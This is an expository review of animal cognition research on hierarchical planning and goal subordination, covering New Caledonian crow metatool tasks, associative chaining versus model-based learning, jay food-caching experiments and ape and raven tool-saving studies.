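# Animal evidence on hierarchical planning and holding goals across subtasks

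## What does it mean to keep a subgoal subordinate to a goal?

Hierarchical planning means organising behaviour into steps, each taken because it serves a more distant goal. For example, a person looks for the car keys in order to drive to the airport and catch a flight. Some animals behave in ways that look similar. Jays hide food that they eat later, New Caledonian crows use one tool to fetch another, and chimpanzees carry probes to termite nests they cannot yet see. Researchers disagree about whether such animals keep the final outcome in mind at every step or run through learned sequences that happen to end well. People who build AI agents face a similar question, since an agent on a long task can get absorbed in a subtask and lose track of its user's goal.

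The idea that behaviour has this layered form goes back to a 1951 paper by the psychologist Karl Lashley on serial order, or how an organism puts its actions in the right sequence. Lashley argued against the view that each movement triggers the next, because typists and musicians often make a movement before feedback from the last one could have triggered it. According to *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior*, his critique had less influence on research with animals because his examples were human. *Simplicity From Complexity in Vertebrate Behavior* extends his conclusion to pigeons, mice and rats, which also learn highly organised sequences. However, an animal can learn such a sequence without knowing what it is for.

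In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram introduced terms for the idea. According to *Information Processing*, they wanted to know whether psychology could use cybernetics, the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback. Their basic unit was a loop in which an organism tests whether things are as they should be, acts, and tests again. *Everyday robotic action* quotes their definition of a Plan as "any hierarchical process in the organism" that can control the order of a sequence of operations.

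### A crow, a stick and a stone

Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, gave wild-caught crows a task in which they had to get a stone before they could get meat. The meat sits on a platform inside a clear box. The platform collapses and releases the meat when the crow drops the stone down a tube in the top. The stone lies inside a second, horizontal tube, beyond the reach of the crow's beak. The crow has a short stick, which it can use to lever out the stone. It can then carry the stone to the box and drop it in.

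Getting the meat is the *distal goal*, the final outcome that the actions serve. Getting the stone is a *subgoal*, an intermediate outcome that matters only because it helps to reach the distal goal. *Subordination* means pursuing a subgoal only while it serves the distal goal, and dropping or changing it when it no longer does. A crow that keeps the stone subordinate to the meat will leave the stone in its tube if the box is empty, if the meat is lying on the floor, or if only a long stick could reach the meat.

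Success on the ordinary task is weak evidence that a crow treats getting the stone as subordinate to getting the meat. As long as the stone always leads to meat, a crow that wants the stone for its own sake behaves the same way as one that wants it to get the meat.

### How a crow could get the meat without planning for it

In *chaining*, each situation triggers the next learned action, with no representation of the final goal. The bird picks up the stick when it sees it, probes the tube when it has a stick in its beak and there is a stone in the tube, and goes to the box when it has a stone in its beak.

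An animal can solve a problem at the first attempt by chaining two habits it has already learned, which an observer might take for insight. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, describe an experiment in which Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons on two separate skills. The birds learned to push a box to a green spot on the floor and, in other sessions, to climb on a fixed box and peck a key that looked like a banana. Then the experimenters put the box some way from the key and removed the green spot. The pigeons pushed the box under the key, climbed up and pecked. Birds that had learned only one of the skills never solved the problem.

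An animal can learn the links of a chain through *model-free* learning. Botvinick and Weinstein (2014), in *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control*, describe a model-free learner as one that stores an estimate of the value of each action in each situation, based on its own experience, and has no internal representation of what causes what. This alone doesn't explain why a crow would come to value an early step such as probing a tube with a stick, which never produces meat.

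The usual answer is *conditioned reinforcement*, in which an object or situation becomes rewarding in itself because it has led to reward. A dog that has often heard a click before getting food will learn to do things whose only result is the click. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, use this process to explain chaining. Once the last situation before the food has acquired value, reaching it rewards the step before, and earlier situations can acquire value in the same way, back to the start of the sequence.

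Suppose, for example, that the meat is worth 10 to the crow and that holding a stick or a stone is worth nothing at first. Whenever the crow moves from one situation to the next, the value of the situation it leaves shifts halfway towards the value of the one it reaches. This ignores effort, and real learning would be slower. On the first run, the crow goes by luck from stick to stone to meat. The stick gains nothing because the stone is still worthless when the crow reaches it, but the stone then rises to 5 when the crow reaches the meat. On the second run, the stick rises to 2.5 because the stone is now worth 5. After five runs, the experimenter removes the meat without the crow noticing.

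| Run | What the crow finds | Value of holding the stick | Value of holding the stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meat | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | Meat | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | Meat | 5 | 8.8 |
| 4 | Meat | 6.9 | 9.4 |
| 5 | Meat | 8.1 | 9.7 |
| 6 | Nothing | 8.9 | 4.8 |
| 7 | Nothing | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| 8 | Nothing | 4.6 | 1.2 |

By run 5 the crow has everything it needs to perform well, and none of it refers to meat. In run 6 the stick becomes more valuable even though the box is empty, because the stone was still worth 9.7 when the crow got it. The stone loses value only when the crow drops it and gets nothing, and that loss doesn't lower the stick's value until the next run.

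One weakness of chaining as an explanation is that the animal must complete the whole sequence by chance before it gets any reward. Enquist and colleagues calculate that an animal with ten possible behaviours would need about 10,000 attempts to find a sequence of four. Fast success by a naive animal would therefore be strong evidence against chaining. But an animal needs far fewer attempts if it has already learned the later steps or sometimes starts close to the reward, and experimenters usually train the parts of a task beforehand. Gruber and colleagues, for example, had already given their crows practice with sticks, stones and both kinds of apparatus.

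In *model-based* learning, by contrast, the animal learns what actions lead to and chooses by predicted outcome. Botvinick and Weinstein describe its knowledge as a model of which action produces which result and an estimate of how good each result is. Planning means using that knowledge to simulate possible courses of action and compare them. A planning crow knows that the stick yields the stone and that the stone yields the meat. It rates the meat at 10 and the stone at 0. The crow works out the stone's importance from the meat each time, so the stone becomes worthless as soon as the crow learns that the box is empty, without repeated disappointments.

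Real animals seem to mix the two. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2025) reviews evidence that conditioned reinforcement turns means into ends. In an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, rats saw a visual cue followed by sugar water. The experimenters then made the rats stop valuing the sugar water by pairing it with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The rats still pressed a lever whose only effect was to bring back the cue.

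Distance from the food may make this worse. Rescorla taught animals that a visual cue predicted food, and then that a tone predicted the cue. After he devalued the food, the animals stopped reacting to the visual cue but kept reacting to the tone. However, Rescorla measured reactions to the signals, while Parkinson's group measured work to obtain one, so the two results are not exactly comparable. Nobody has yet tested whether animals would keep working for the tone.

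Rigoli suggests that evolution allows animals to value a reliable waypoint for its own sake because planning all the way to the final outcome takes too much computation, in chess and probably in hunting, and valuing the waypoint makes the problem manageable. Rigoli likens these acquired rewards to subgoals. On the strict definition, though, an outcome that an animal values for its own sake is no longer a subgoal, so an animal can plan for something without subordinating it to a further goal. For example, a crow with an excellent model of sticks and tubes might plan how to get a stone that it wants for no further reason.

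### Breaking the link between stone and meat

To find out whether the crow is after the stone or the meat, an experimenter has to change the task so that the two no longer go together, or so that the crow cannot simply react to what it sees. Five changes are the main ways to do this. Below, "the planning crow" means a crow that plans for the meat and gives the stone no value of its own.

| Change | A chaining crow | A planning crow |
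|---|---|---|
| Remove the meat | Levers out the stone anyway and gives up only after repeated failures | Leaves the stone alone once it knows that the box is empty |
| Open a shortcut by supplying a stone at the start | Uses the stone to fetch another tool, if it has learned to do that with its first tool | Takes the stone straight to the box |
| Offer a wrong tool as well as the right one | Fetches whichever tool has paid best in the past | Fetches the tool that will reach the food this time |
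| Hide the stages from one another | Stalls or picks at random, since nothing in view triggers the right action | Remembers where the useful tool is and goes there |
| Change what the crow will want, for instance by putting it off the meat | Starts the sequence as before | Does not start, provided it knows that it no longer likes the meat |

Each of these predicted results could have another explanation. A chaining crow would also stop when the meat is removed if the sight of meat is part of what triggers its first action, which may be the case if it has always seen meat when it began. The opposite result is just as hard to interpret. In their first experiment, Wimpenny and colleagues found that one crow, Uék, extracted tools on every trial without food, but they declined to infer that food played no part in her behaviour on the other trials. The tools could have acquired some value of their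 own while she was still pursuing the food.

When a crow that already has a stone drops it straight into the box to get the meat, this shortcut is evidence that the crow is keeping track of the goal only if it has had the right training. Otherwise, it may just be performing the last step of a learned sequence. Gruber and colleagues addressed this by also teaching crows the mirror-image problem, in which they use a stone to get a stick and the stick to get meat from a tube. After that training, a crow that starts with a stone might need it to get either the meat or the stick, depending on where the meat is. The researchers predicted that a crow with no representation of the final goal would use the stone to try to get one of the intermediate tools. Even so, a crow could gradually learn to drop the stone in the box whenever it sees a stone and meat on the platform together, so early trials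 are stronger evidence than a high score after sixty trials.

Wimpenny and colleagues reason that a bird that extracts tools because they have become rewarding should extract useful and useless ones alike, while a bird that plans should choose the tool it currently needs. This test is more informative when the correct tool varies between trials. If the same tool is always correct, as they point out was the case in an earlier study of rooks, the bird only has to learn a simple discrimination.

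Hiding the stages addresses another simple explanation, that the crow carries on because it sees each action bring it nearer to the food. In Gruber's experiment, a wooden shield kept each stage in its own compartment. The crow could inspect all the compartments for a minute beforehand, and the position of the useful tool changed from trial to trial. To succeed, the crow must remember what is where. It is less clear whether it must also plan. Enquist and colleagues note that an associative learner could attach values to remembered combinations of stimuli as well as to present ones, though it would need more memory and learning time.

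The last of these tests is the strongest because it changes neither the apparatus nor anything the animal sees.

 

Psychologists call this last change *outcome devaluation*, and it is half of the standard test for goal-directed action. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* sets out the classical criteria, by which an action is goal-directed if it depends on both the current value of the goal and the causal link between action and outcome. The other half of the test, *contingency degradation*, tests the causal link. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the typical procedure, in which a rat learns to press a lever for food, the experimenter then delivers the same food whether or not the rat presses, and the rat presses less.

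Most devaluation experiments involve a single action. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, used two in a row, which is the case that matters for subgoals. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get water. In a later half-hour session, the same sequence earned them sugar solution instead. Eight rats received lithium chloride straight after that session, which gave them an aversion to the sugar. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to have that effect. The next day the rats could perform both actions but got nothing for them. The rats with the aversion cut back on the second action but performed the first as often as the other rats did.

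Although this looks like run 6 of the crow's chain, where the drop in value had reached the last link but not the first, a second experiment makes that explanation hard to defend. All sixteen rats fell ill straight after the sugar session, and half of them then tasted the sugar again in the same chamber, with the lever and chain removed. Those rats performed the first action less often too. They had never performed it and then received sugar they disliked, so step-by-step learning could not have lowered that action's value. The first action must have had some connection with the sugar itself.

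Balleine and colleagues conclude that a rat has to taste the sugar and discover that it no longer likes it before its actions earlier in the sequence change. The action just before the reward drops at once, and they suggest this is because the cues around it excite the rat about the sugar and illness removes that excitement directly. This complicates tests of planning, because an animal that continues with the first step after the goal has lost its value may be chaining, or it may be planning for a goal whose new value it has not yet discovered. Rigoli also notes that actions tend to resist devaluation after long training but not after short training, so an animal could begin by working for the food and end up acting out of habit.

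### Four abilities that look alike

Long action sequences involve at least four abilities, and an animal could have any of them without the others. Studies of these sequences often treat success as evidence of planning in general.

*Nesting* means organising actions into short routines that form parts of a longer one. Language shows this most clearly. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* (Palazzolo, 2025) uses the sentence "Poor John ran away", which divides into "poor John" and "ran away", and then into words. A flat string would have only the words. The crow's behaviour likewise divides into a routine for extracting the stone and a routine for releasing the meat. But an observer can describe nearly any action this way, and *Everyday robotic action* warns that the description need not match how the organism controls the action.

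Even if the crow stores the two routines as units, it does not follow that the crow is planning. Botvinick and Weinstein describe a routine as having conditions for starting and stopping, a rule for what to do in between, and a "pseudo-reward" for reaching its own end point. Both model-free and model-based learners can use such routines. Nesting may even interfere with subordination. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes a two-stage choice task in which subjects who had just won a reward tended to repeat their first choice, regardless of any change in the value of its outcome. The proposed explanation is that they were choosing a whole sequence and did not always register a change in the value of something inside it. Subordination does not require nesting, either. Botvinick and Weinstein simulate a planner that considers only single movements and still finds its way through a set of rooms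 to a goal, though more slowly than planners equipped with routines for reaching the doorways.

*Anticipation* is acting now for a need or opportunity that is not yet present, as when a crow holds on to a stone with no box in sight. *What can associative learning do for planning?* argues that conditioned reinforcement is enough to explain this, because the stone has become valuable and the crow can pick it up without imagining future food. A crow that learned this way might keep collecting stones long after the boxes were gone.

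*Persistence* is staying with a goal through delay, distraction or temptation. This too can come from chaining, because waiting is a behaviour that an animal can learn through reward. Enquist and colleagues simulated an animal that could take a reward worth 1 at once, or wait, with a penalty of 0.2, and then take a reward worth 5. At first it rarely waited, but when it happened to wait and then take the larger reward, the intermediate situation gained value, and waiting gradually became its usual choice. Persistence can also violate subordination, as when the crow keeps fetching stones for an empty box.

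We can tell whether a subgoal is subordinate only when circumstances change and it stops being useful, so a long, flawless performance without such a change is poor evidence. Subordination also doesn't imply that an animal can wait or plan ahead. A crow that abandons the stone as soon as it learns the box is empty may still be unable to wait ten seconds, and it may never keep a stone for the next day.

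## Do jays store food for tomorrow's needs?

Many birds of the crow family hide food and come back for it later, which biologists call *caching*. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) note in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future* that Eurasian jays and Clark's nutcrackers get through long winters mainly on food they hid the season before. According to Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, jays and nutcrackers hide food in thousands of small cracks and patches of loose soil, leave it there for hours to months, and have a 50–99% chance of recovering it. Their searches are not random, and they rely on sight rather than smell.

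Caching is useful for studying anticipation because the bird gives up food it could eat now for a later benefit, and an experimenter can control what the bird finds when it returns. Jays also cache without training. But caching alone is no evidence that a jay is thinking about tomorrow, since natural selection could favour birds that hide whatever they don't eat. It would be better evidence if a jay changed what it hid, or where, to suit the specific conditions it would face when it returned.

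Even that might not be enough, according to the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, which holds that only humans can set aside what they want now and act for a later need, as when someone shops for dinner right after a large lunch. On this view, any other animal that seems to prepare for the future is either following an inborn routine or responding to something it currently feels. A hungry squirrel gathering nuts doesn't contradict the hypothesis, because its present hunger could be driving it. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) reports that in tests outside the crow family, squirrel monkeys passed, while rats and rhesus macaques appear to have failed.

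### The room without breakfast

Caroline Raby and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested the hypothesis in 2007 with eight western scrub-jays, a North American species that later papers call the California scrub-jay. The birds lived in large cages with three rooms in a row. National Geographic's *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* describes the daily routine. In the evening the jays ate powdered pine nuts, which they could not hide. They went without food overnight, and in the morning the researchers moved each bird into one of the two end rooms for two hours. Breakfast was always served in one end room and never in the other.

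This went on for six days. On the sixth evening, the jays got food they could hide and access to both end rooms. They hid more of the food in the room where they had gone without breakfast.

The powder kept the birds from learning by reward where to hide food. No jay had hidden food in either room during the experiment and come back to find it, so none had previously been rewarded for its choice of room.

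*Episodic memory in animals?* describes a second experiment in which the jays were given breakfast in both end rooms, peanuts in one and kibble in the other. When they got their one chance to cache food, the jays preferred to hide in each room the food that had been missing there. Raby and colleagues concluded that the birds were providing for the next morning regardless of what they wanted at the time.

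However, the jays' present and future desires did not conflict in these experiments. A bird that likes pine nuts in the evening will also like them at breakfast, so it could hide them for tomorrow without overriding any current desire.

### Storing a food the bird doesn't want

*Specific satiety* can create a conflict between what an animal wants now and what it will want later. An animal that has just eaten its fill of one food loses interest in that food but still wants others. Correia, Dickinson and Clayton (2007) used this effect by feeding scrub-jays one food before they cached and a different food before they recovered their caches. A jay full of peanuts, for example, has little use for them now, but it should cache them if it will be full of a different food at recovery.

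On the first trial, the jays hid less of the food they were full of, as the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis predicts. On the second and third trials, they switched to hiding the food they would want at recovery. Cheke and Clayton (2012) tested Eurasian jays that had to store food for two later occasions, when they would want different foods, and reported that the birds hid food to suit each one.

Davies and Clayton regard the two studies as clear evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. However, the scrub-jays changed their behaviour only after they had recovered stored food, so they may have learned from the result.

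### Explanations that don't need foresight

The *mnemonic association hypothesis* describes how the jays could have learned this without foresight. When a jay digs up a peanut and enjoys it, it remembers hiding a peanut in that spot. The memory links today's reward to what the bird did days ago, so it hides more peanuts there next time. This requires a good memory, but the jay only has to recall the past when it recovers the food, and then repeat what worked.

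The same process could account for an earlier finding. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson report in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays* that the birds hid less of a food if they kept finding it spoiled or stolen. The researchers took this as evidence that jays look ahead, because the delay between hiding and recovery was too long for ordinary reward and punishment to work. But reward and punishment would still work across that delay if the birds remembered hiding the food.

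De Kort and colleagues (2007) found a result that fits this kind of learning rather well. They repeatedly moved scrub-jays' caches from one place to another, and the jays then chose to cache in the second place, as they might if they were planning ahead. When the researchers added a third place, which had never yielded any food, the jays used it as much as the second. They had learned to avoid the first place, where their caches disappeared, but showed no preference for the place where the food turned up.

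Mnemonic association cannot explain Raby's results, because her jays had no earlier recovery to learn from. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested another explanation, now called the *compensatory caching hypothesis*: jays may tend to hide a food in places where they have not come across it before. A jay with this tendency would stock the room without breakfast even if it did not anticipate the next morning. The tendency would also spread each kind of food widely, so that a thief who raided one place would not get all of it. Observations of wild American crows offer some support. Amodio and colleagues mention that the crows never hid walnuts near the trees they came from and carried them up to two kilometres away.

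The two hypotheses together explain all the experiments, though neither does alone. A jay could easily have both processes, which weakens the objection that planning is better because it is one explanation rather than two.

The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis objected to the satiety result. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, they argued that the scrub-jays did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable, although the experiment is usually described as showing that the jays switched to it. This matters because a jay can learn to store less of a disappointing food without foreseeing what it will want instead.

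### Making the explanations disagree

Raby's design cannot separate planning from compensatory caching, because the room that had no food on past mornings was also the room where a jay would expect no food the next morning. Amodio and colleagues separated them by varying whether food was available from one morning to the next. They began with nine Eurasian jays and three compartments. Each bird spent fifteen minutes in one compartment every morning for nine days, rotating through the three in a fixed order. In the simpler of their two experiments, the bird found powdered food every other morning and an empty bowl on the mornings between.

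The compartments changed on a three-day cycle and the food on a two-day cycle, so the compartment that had most often been empty was the one due to have food next. The table shows this for a bird that found food on the first morning.

| Compartment | Days visited | What the bird found | What is due next | A planning jay | A compensating jay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 7 | Food, nothing, food | Nothing, on day 10 | Hides food here | Hides less here |
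| B | 2, 5, 8 | Nothing, food, nothing | Food, on day 11 | Hides less here | Hides most here |
| C | 3, 6, 9 | Food, nothing, food | Nothing, on day 12 | Hides food here too, if it plans beyond the next day | Hides less here |

About three hours after the ninth morning session, the researchers gave each bird fifty nuts and fifteen minutes to hide them in any of the compartments. Their earlier experiment followed the same schedule, but the two conditions were peanuts and macadamia nuts instead of food and no food.

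Six birds reached the final test in each experiment, and the results supported neither hypothesis well. The researchers used the birds' behavior to calculate the probability of each explanation relative to the others they considered. In the experiment with two kinds of nut, the explanation that each bird had its own taste in nuts and ignored the compartments had a probability of 0.997. Planning had a probability of at most 0.0014, and compensatory caching 0.00001. The small advantage of planning over compensatory caching came from a single bird, Lisbon. The data were also limited, as one jay hid nothing and another hid only one item.

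The simpler experiment gave a less one-sided result. The explanation in which compartments made no difference came out at 0.72, compensatory caching at 0.16 and planning at 0.002. Three of the six birds spread their nuts almost evenly. Quito, for example, hid nine nuts in one compartment and eight in each of two others.

This is weaker evidence against planning than it appears. To pass, a planning jay had to work out two overlapping cycles from nine 15-minute visits, whereas Raby's jays only had to learn that one room was always empty, and had two hours every morning to do it. A jay that could foresee an empty room might still miss the pattern. A compensating jay had an easier task, but it also had little information, because the compartments differed only in whether they had provided one meal or two. Amodio and colleagues also point out that their jays lived as a group and could watch one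 another enter the compartments. They conclude that, with one test per bird, the experiments rule out only very large effects of planning or compensation.

### The Canada jays

*No evidence for future planning in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)* (2021) is harder to dismiss because it used Raby's procedure. Robert Martin and colleagues report that their birds did the opposite of the scrub-jays and stored food where it was usually available. Planning and compensatory caching both predict more food in the room without breakfast, so the result counts against both. Perhaps the birds became attracted to the room where they had eaten, as conditioned reinforcement would predict. Martin and colleagues suggest that researchers reconsider whether complex cognition explains caching in jays.

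Brea and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that six birds may have been too few. A small sample can easily hide a real effect, but it explains less well why the birds leaned the other way.

Canada jays generally store food carefully. Martin, in *Food Caching Decisions in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, found that captive birds favoured conifers as hiding places, changed how they protected food according to the risk of theft, and adjusted the nutrients in what they stored. They failed only to provide for a short-term shortage. A bird can evidently store food well enough to feed itself and its young through a northern winter without anticipating what it will need the next day.

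More recent reviews have not settled the matter. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, from 2025, reports the scrub-jay result alongside the failure to reproduce it in Canada jays, though this is not quite a failed replication because different species may behave differently. *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory*, a 2024 study, mentions that later work also did not reproduce earlier evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches flexibly. The 2024 study itself found that the birds could recall details of an event that they had had no reason to memorise. This gives some support to the idea that jays can imagine the future, since in humans remembering events and imagining the future seem to depend on the same parts of the brain. But mnemonic association also requires a memory for events, so the finding is consistent with either explanation.

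### A simulated jay

Brea and colleagues built a simulated jay that cannot look ahead and checked how much of the evidence it could reproduce. The simulation has three main parts.

One part tracks hunger separately for each food. Eating peanuts lowers the jay's hunger for peanuts more than its hunger for worms, and this affects what it eats and what it hides.

Another part is memory. When the jay sees a tray, it recalls what food it hid there and how long ago. It also learns what food is like at each age, so it can come to avoid three-day-old crickets and still dig up fresh ones.

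The last part decides where to hide things. For every pairing of a food with a place, the jay has a *caching weight* between 0 and 1, and a higher weight makes it more likely to hide that food there. The weights change when the jay tries to recover food:

- After a theft, the weight w falls by b × w, where b is a learning rate. Spoiled food lowers it in the same way, at its own rate.
- After a fresh find, w rises by a × p × (1 − w), where a is another learning rate and p is how much the jay wants to eat that food at that moment.

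Suppose the weight for hiding worms in a certain tray is 0.5, a is 0.5 and b is 0.2. If the jay finds the tray robbed, the weight drops to 0.4. If it finds a fresh worm when it is keen on worms (p = 0.8), the weight rises to 0.7. If it finds one when it is already full of worms (p = 0.1), the weight rises only to 0.525.

This is enough to produce the switch in the satiety experiments. The model increases the weight of the food that the jay wants at recovery, so the jay tends to hide more of it next time, even if it is full of that food while hiding it. The model stores only what the jay liked last time and includes no prediction of what it will want, so it is a mathematical form of mnemonic association.

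The model needs one more rule to account for Raby's experiments, because her birds never recovered any of the food they hid. Whenever the simulated jay is very hungry for a food, its weights for hiding that food in the places around it slowly increase. Mornings in the room without breakfast therefore make the jay more likely to hide pine nuts there. The rule also works for the second experiment, because a jay that gets only peanuts for breakfast is still hungry for kibble. Brea and colleagues acknowledge that this rule amounts to compensatory caching.

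They fitted the simulation to 28 published experiments, including eleven on memory, eleven on planning and five on satiety, and ran it a thousand times for each. A run counted as a success if all the most important statistical tests gave the same result as with the real birds, significant or not. With the original numbers of birds, 48–55% of runs succeeded, rising to 85–90% with ten times as many birds.

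Those percentages also affect how to interpret the real experiments. If simulated jays known to have a tendency often fail to show it in groups of the usual size, one negative result with six birds is weak evidence. One positive result is weak evidence too, because small samples also produce flukes and exaggerated effects.

#### Why a planner did no better

Brea and colleagues then replaced the caching weights with an explicit planning module. This simulated jay keeps a record of the trays it has seen, how hungry it was and what it found. Before hiding something, it searches the record for a past situation that resembles the last few entries, replays what happened next, and favours places where things turned out well. It fit the experimental results no better than the simulated jay without foresight.

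This is probably because the two jays draw on the same experiences, and in the experiments those experiences seldom lead them to act differently. If a tray has been robbed twice, the first jay avoids it because the weight it gives the tray has fallen, and the planner avoids it because its replay ends in an empty tray. Telling them apart would require a change in circumstances, as with the chaining crow and the planning crow. Brea and colleagues propose an experiment that they expect to distinguish the two with a moderate number of birds.

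The simulation shows that jays could manage without foresight, but not that they do. Brea and colleagues fitted it separately to most of the 28 experiments, because simple models with one set of values for all of them could not capture how much the experiments differed. Fitting it this way made it very flexible. Their models have between 8 and 45 adjustable parameters, and Raby's planning study supplied only five numbers to fit, so success there proves very little. The rule that accounts for Raby's results also assumes a tendency that Amodio and colleagues had tested for directly and not found. Brea and colleagues acknowledge that their planner was only one possible design, and a better one might have fitted the data better than the models without foresight.

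### Is hiding food a step towards eating it?

Jays act for needs they do not yet have, and in that sense they anticipate the future. The stronger claim, that they picture the next morning and prepare for it, rests mainly on evidence from eight scrub-jays, which could have a simpler explanation.

Researchers have given much less attention to the separate question of whether jays treat caching as *subordinate* to eating. The best evidence comes from how they recover their caches. In one of the experiments that Brea and colleagues simulated, scrub-jays hid peanuts and crickets in three trays on three successive days. They had learned earlier that crickets stay fresh for three days. When they opened the first two trays, each after three days, the crickets had rotted. They then searched the third tray less for crickets than for peanuts, although they had hidden those crickets before learning that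 they would rot so soon. Their searching depended on what the food was now worth to them, as we would expect if they search only in order to eat.

But searching and eating are just one step apart, and the simulated jay gets the same result by lowering the value it assigns to crickets of that age. The experiment cannot show whether a jay would use a bad outcome to revalue the earlier steps in a longer series of actions.

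Hiding food may not serve any further goal the jay has. Brea and colleagues note that jays cache mostly in seasons when food is plentiful, and their simulated birds have a preference for caching stones but none for eating them. If real jays hide stones, they probably find hiding attractive in itself. Such a bird would still have food in winter, because natural selection would have favored a liking for hiding things that are usually edible.

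To find out, a researcher could interrupt a jay after it had hidden some of its nuts in the room without breakfast, and let it learn that breakfast would be served there after all. A jay that was hiding nuts for the morning should then stop or hide the rest elsewhere, while one that simply liked hiding them there should carry on. The experiments above changed conditions only between caching sessions. Even this test would involve only a single subgoal, since a jay that already has a nut needs nothing else before it can hide it.

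## Do apes, ravens and crows save a tool because they foresee its use?

Jays hide food naturally, so a sceptic can attribute almost anything they do with food to a specialised instinct. Tool use is harder to explain this way, at least in animals that don't use such tools in the wild. An orangutan that picks up a plastic tube it has no use for at the time, and still has the tube the next morning when there is an apparatus to put it in, may have foreseen the apparatus.

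In 2005, the psychologist Endel Tulving proposed a test of this kind, the *spoon test*, based on an Estonian children's story. *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* (Scarf, Smith and Stuart, 2014) retells the story. A girl dreams that she is at a birthday party with chocolate pudding, but she can't eat any because each guest needs their own spoon and she has none. The next night she goes to bed holding one. In the test, an animal learns about a problem, later gets a chance to take an object that will solve it, and later still meets the problem again. Tulving believed that only humans can mentally revisit the past and picture the future, which researchers call *mental time travel*, but he accepted that an animal passing the test would prove him wrong.

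According to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, an animal passes a test of foresight only if it collects the tool in a different place from the task and keeps it, with nothing around to remind it of the task. Scarf and colleagues count an ape as successful only if it picks the right tool, takes it away and brings it back, because an ape might pick up a tool simply because that tool has produced food before. Young children find such tests hard. In one version, children had to choose a key for a locked box they had seen 15 minutes earlier. The correct key was chosen by 65% of four-year-olds but only 29% of three-year-olds, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four keys.

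### Apes that brought the tool back

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call published the first test of this question in apes in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). Scientific American reported at the time that they trained five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get fruit out of an apparatus. Scarf and colleagues give results for six of these apes. Each ape had five minutes with two suitable and six unsuitable tools while a barrier blocked the apparatus. It then went to a waiting room, and the experimenters removed any tools it had left behind. An hour later it could return, and if it had brought a suitable tool, it could use the apparatus.

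The apes' success rates varied widely. An orangutan called Dokana succeeded on 15 of 16 trials and a bonobo called Joey on two. Scarf and colleagues estimate that an ape choosing and carrying at random would succeed about 13% of the time, and three of the six apes did better than that chance level. Apes also succeeded after a 14-hour delay. They could see the apparatus while choosing, which might have prompted them, but in a third experiment they succeeded without seeing it.

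Mulcahy and Call tried to rule out ordinary reward learning with a fourth experiment. Apes new to the tests received food if they brought back the right tool, but they had no use for the tool. If reward alone explained the carrying, these apes should have learned to bring the tool back too. They brought it back on only 2 of 16 occasions. But the connection between tool and food was less obvious in this version, so an animal learning from reward might have missed it.

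Osvath and Osvath (2008) tested whether apes would give up food for a tool. Two chimpanzees and an orangutan learned to suck fruit soup through a plastic hose. Then, in a room where they couldn't see the soup, they chose one of four objects and waited about 70 minutes. Scarf and colleagues report that the apes succeeded on 11 or 12 of 14 trials. When one of the four objects was a grape, all three apes did about as well as before, passing up the grape to get the soup later.

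The study also tested whether the apes had simply come to like hoses. Bräuer and Call (2015) mention in *Apes Produce Tools for Future Use* that the apes valued several identical tools no more than one when the task required only one. This is evidence against a general liking for hoses, though an ape could also have learned that a spare hose brings nothing extra. In 2009, Thomas Suddendorf and two colleagues criticised each of the experiments in detail. Mathias Osvath replied in *Great ape foresight is looking great* (2010) that they had overlooked how the experiments served as controls for one another.

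Other apes did much worse. Dufour and Sterck tested ten chimpanzees that had learned to reach a bottle of juice with a hook. Seven failed all 17 trials, and the other three succeeded five, five and seven times. According to the abstract of *Chimpanzees fail to plan in an exchange task* (2008), every chimpanzee failed when it had to save an object to trade with a person later.

### Ravens with stones and bottle caps

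Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, adapted the ape tests for five hand-raised ravens. Ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. In one task the bird had to drop a stone into a box to release food, and in the other it had to trade a bottle cap to a person for food. Four ravens took part in each task.

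The ravens first practised, with 35 trials on the cap and far fewer on the stone. They also had the chance to learn that certain other objects were useless. In the tests, a raven chose from a tray holding the useful object and three useless ones. While choosing, it could see neither the box nor the person it would trade with. In some tests the tray also held a piece of food, less attractive than the reward the bird could earn later. When the tray held food but no useful object, the ravens always took the food.

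| Test, in the order run | Wait before use | Food on the tray | Chose the stone | Chose the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| Second | 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| Third | 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| Fourth | No wait | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

The ravens also used most of what they chose. In the first test, for instance, they traded about 78% of the caps.

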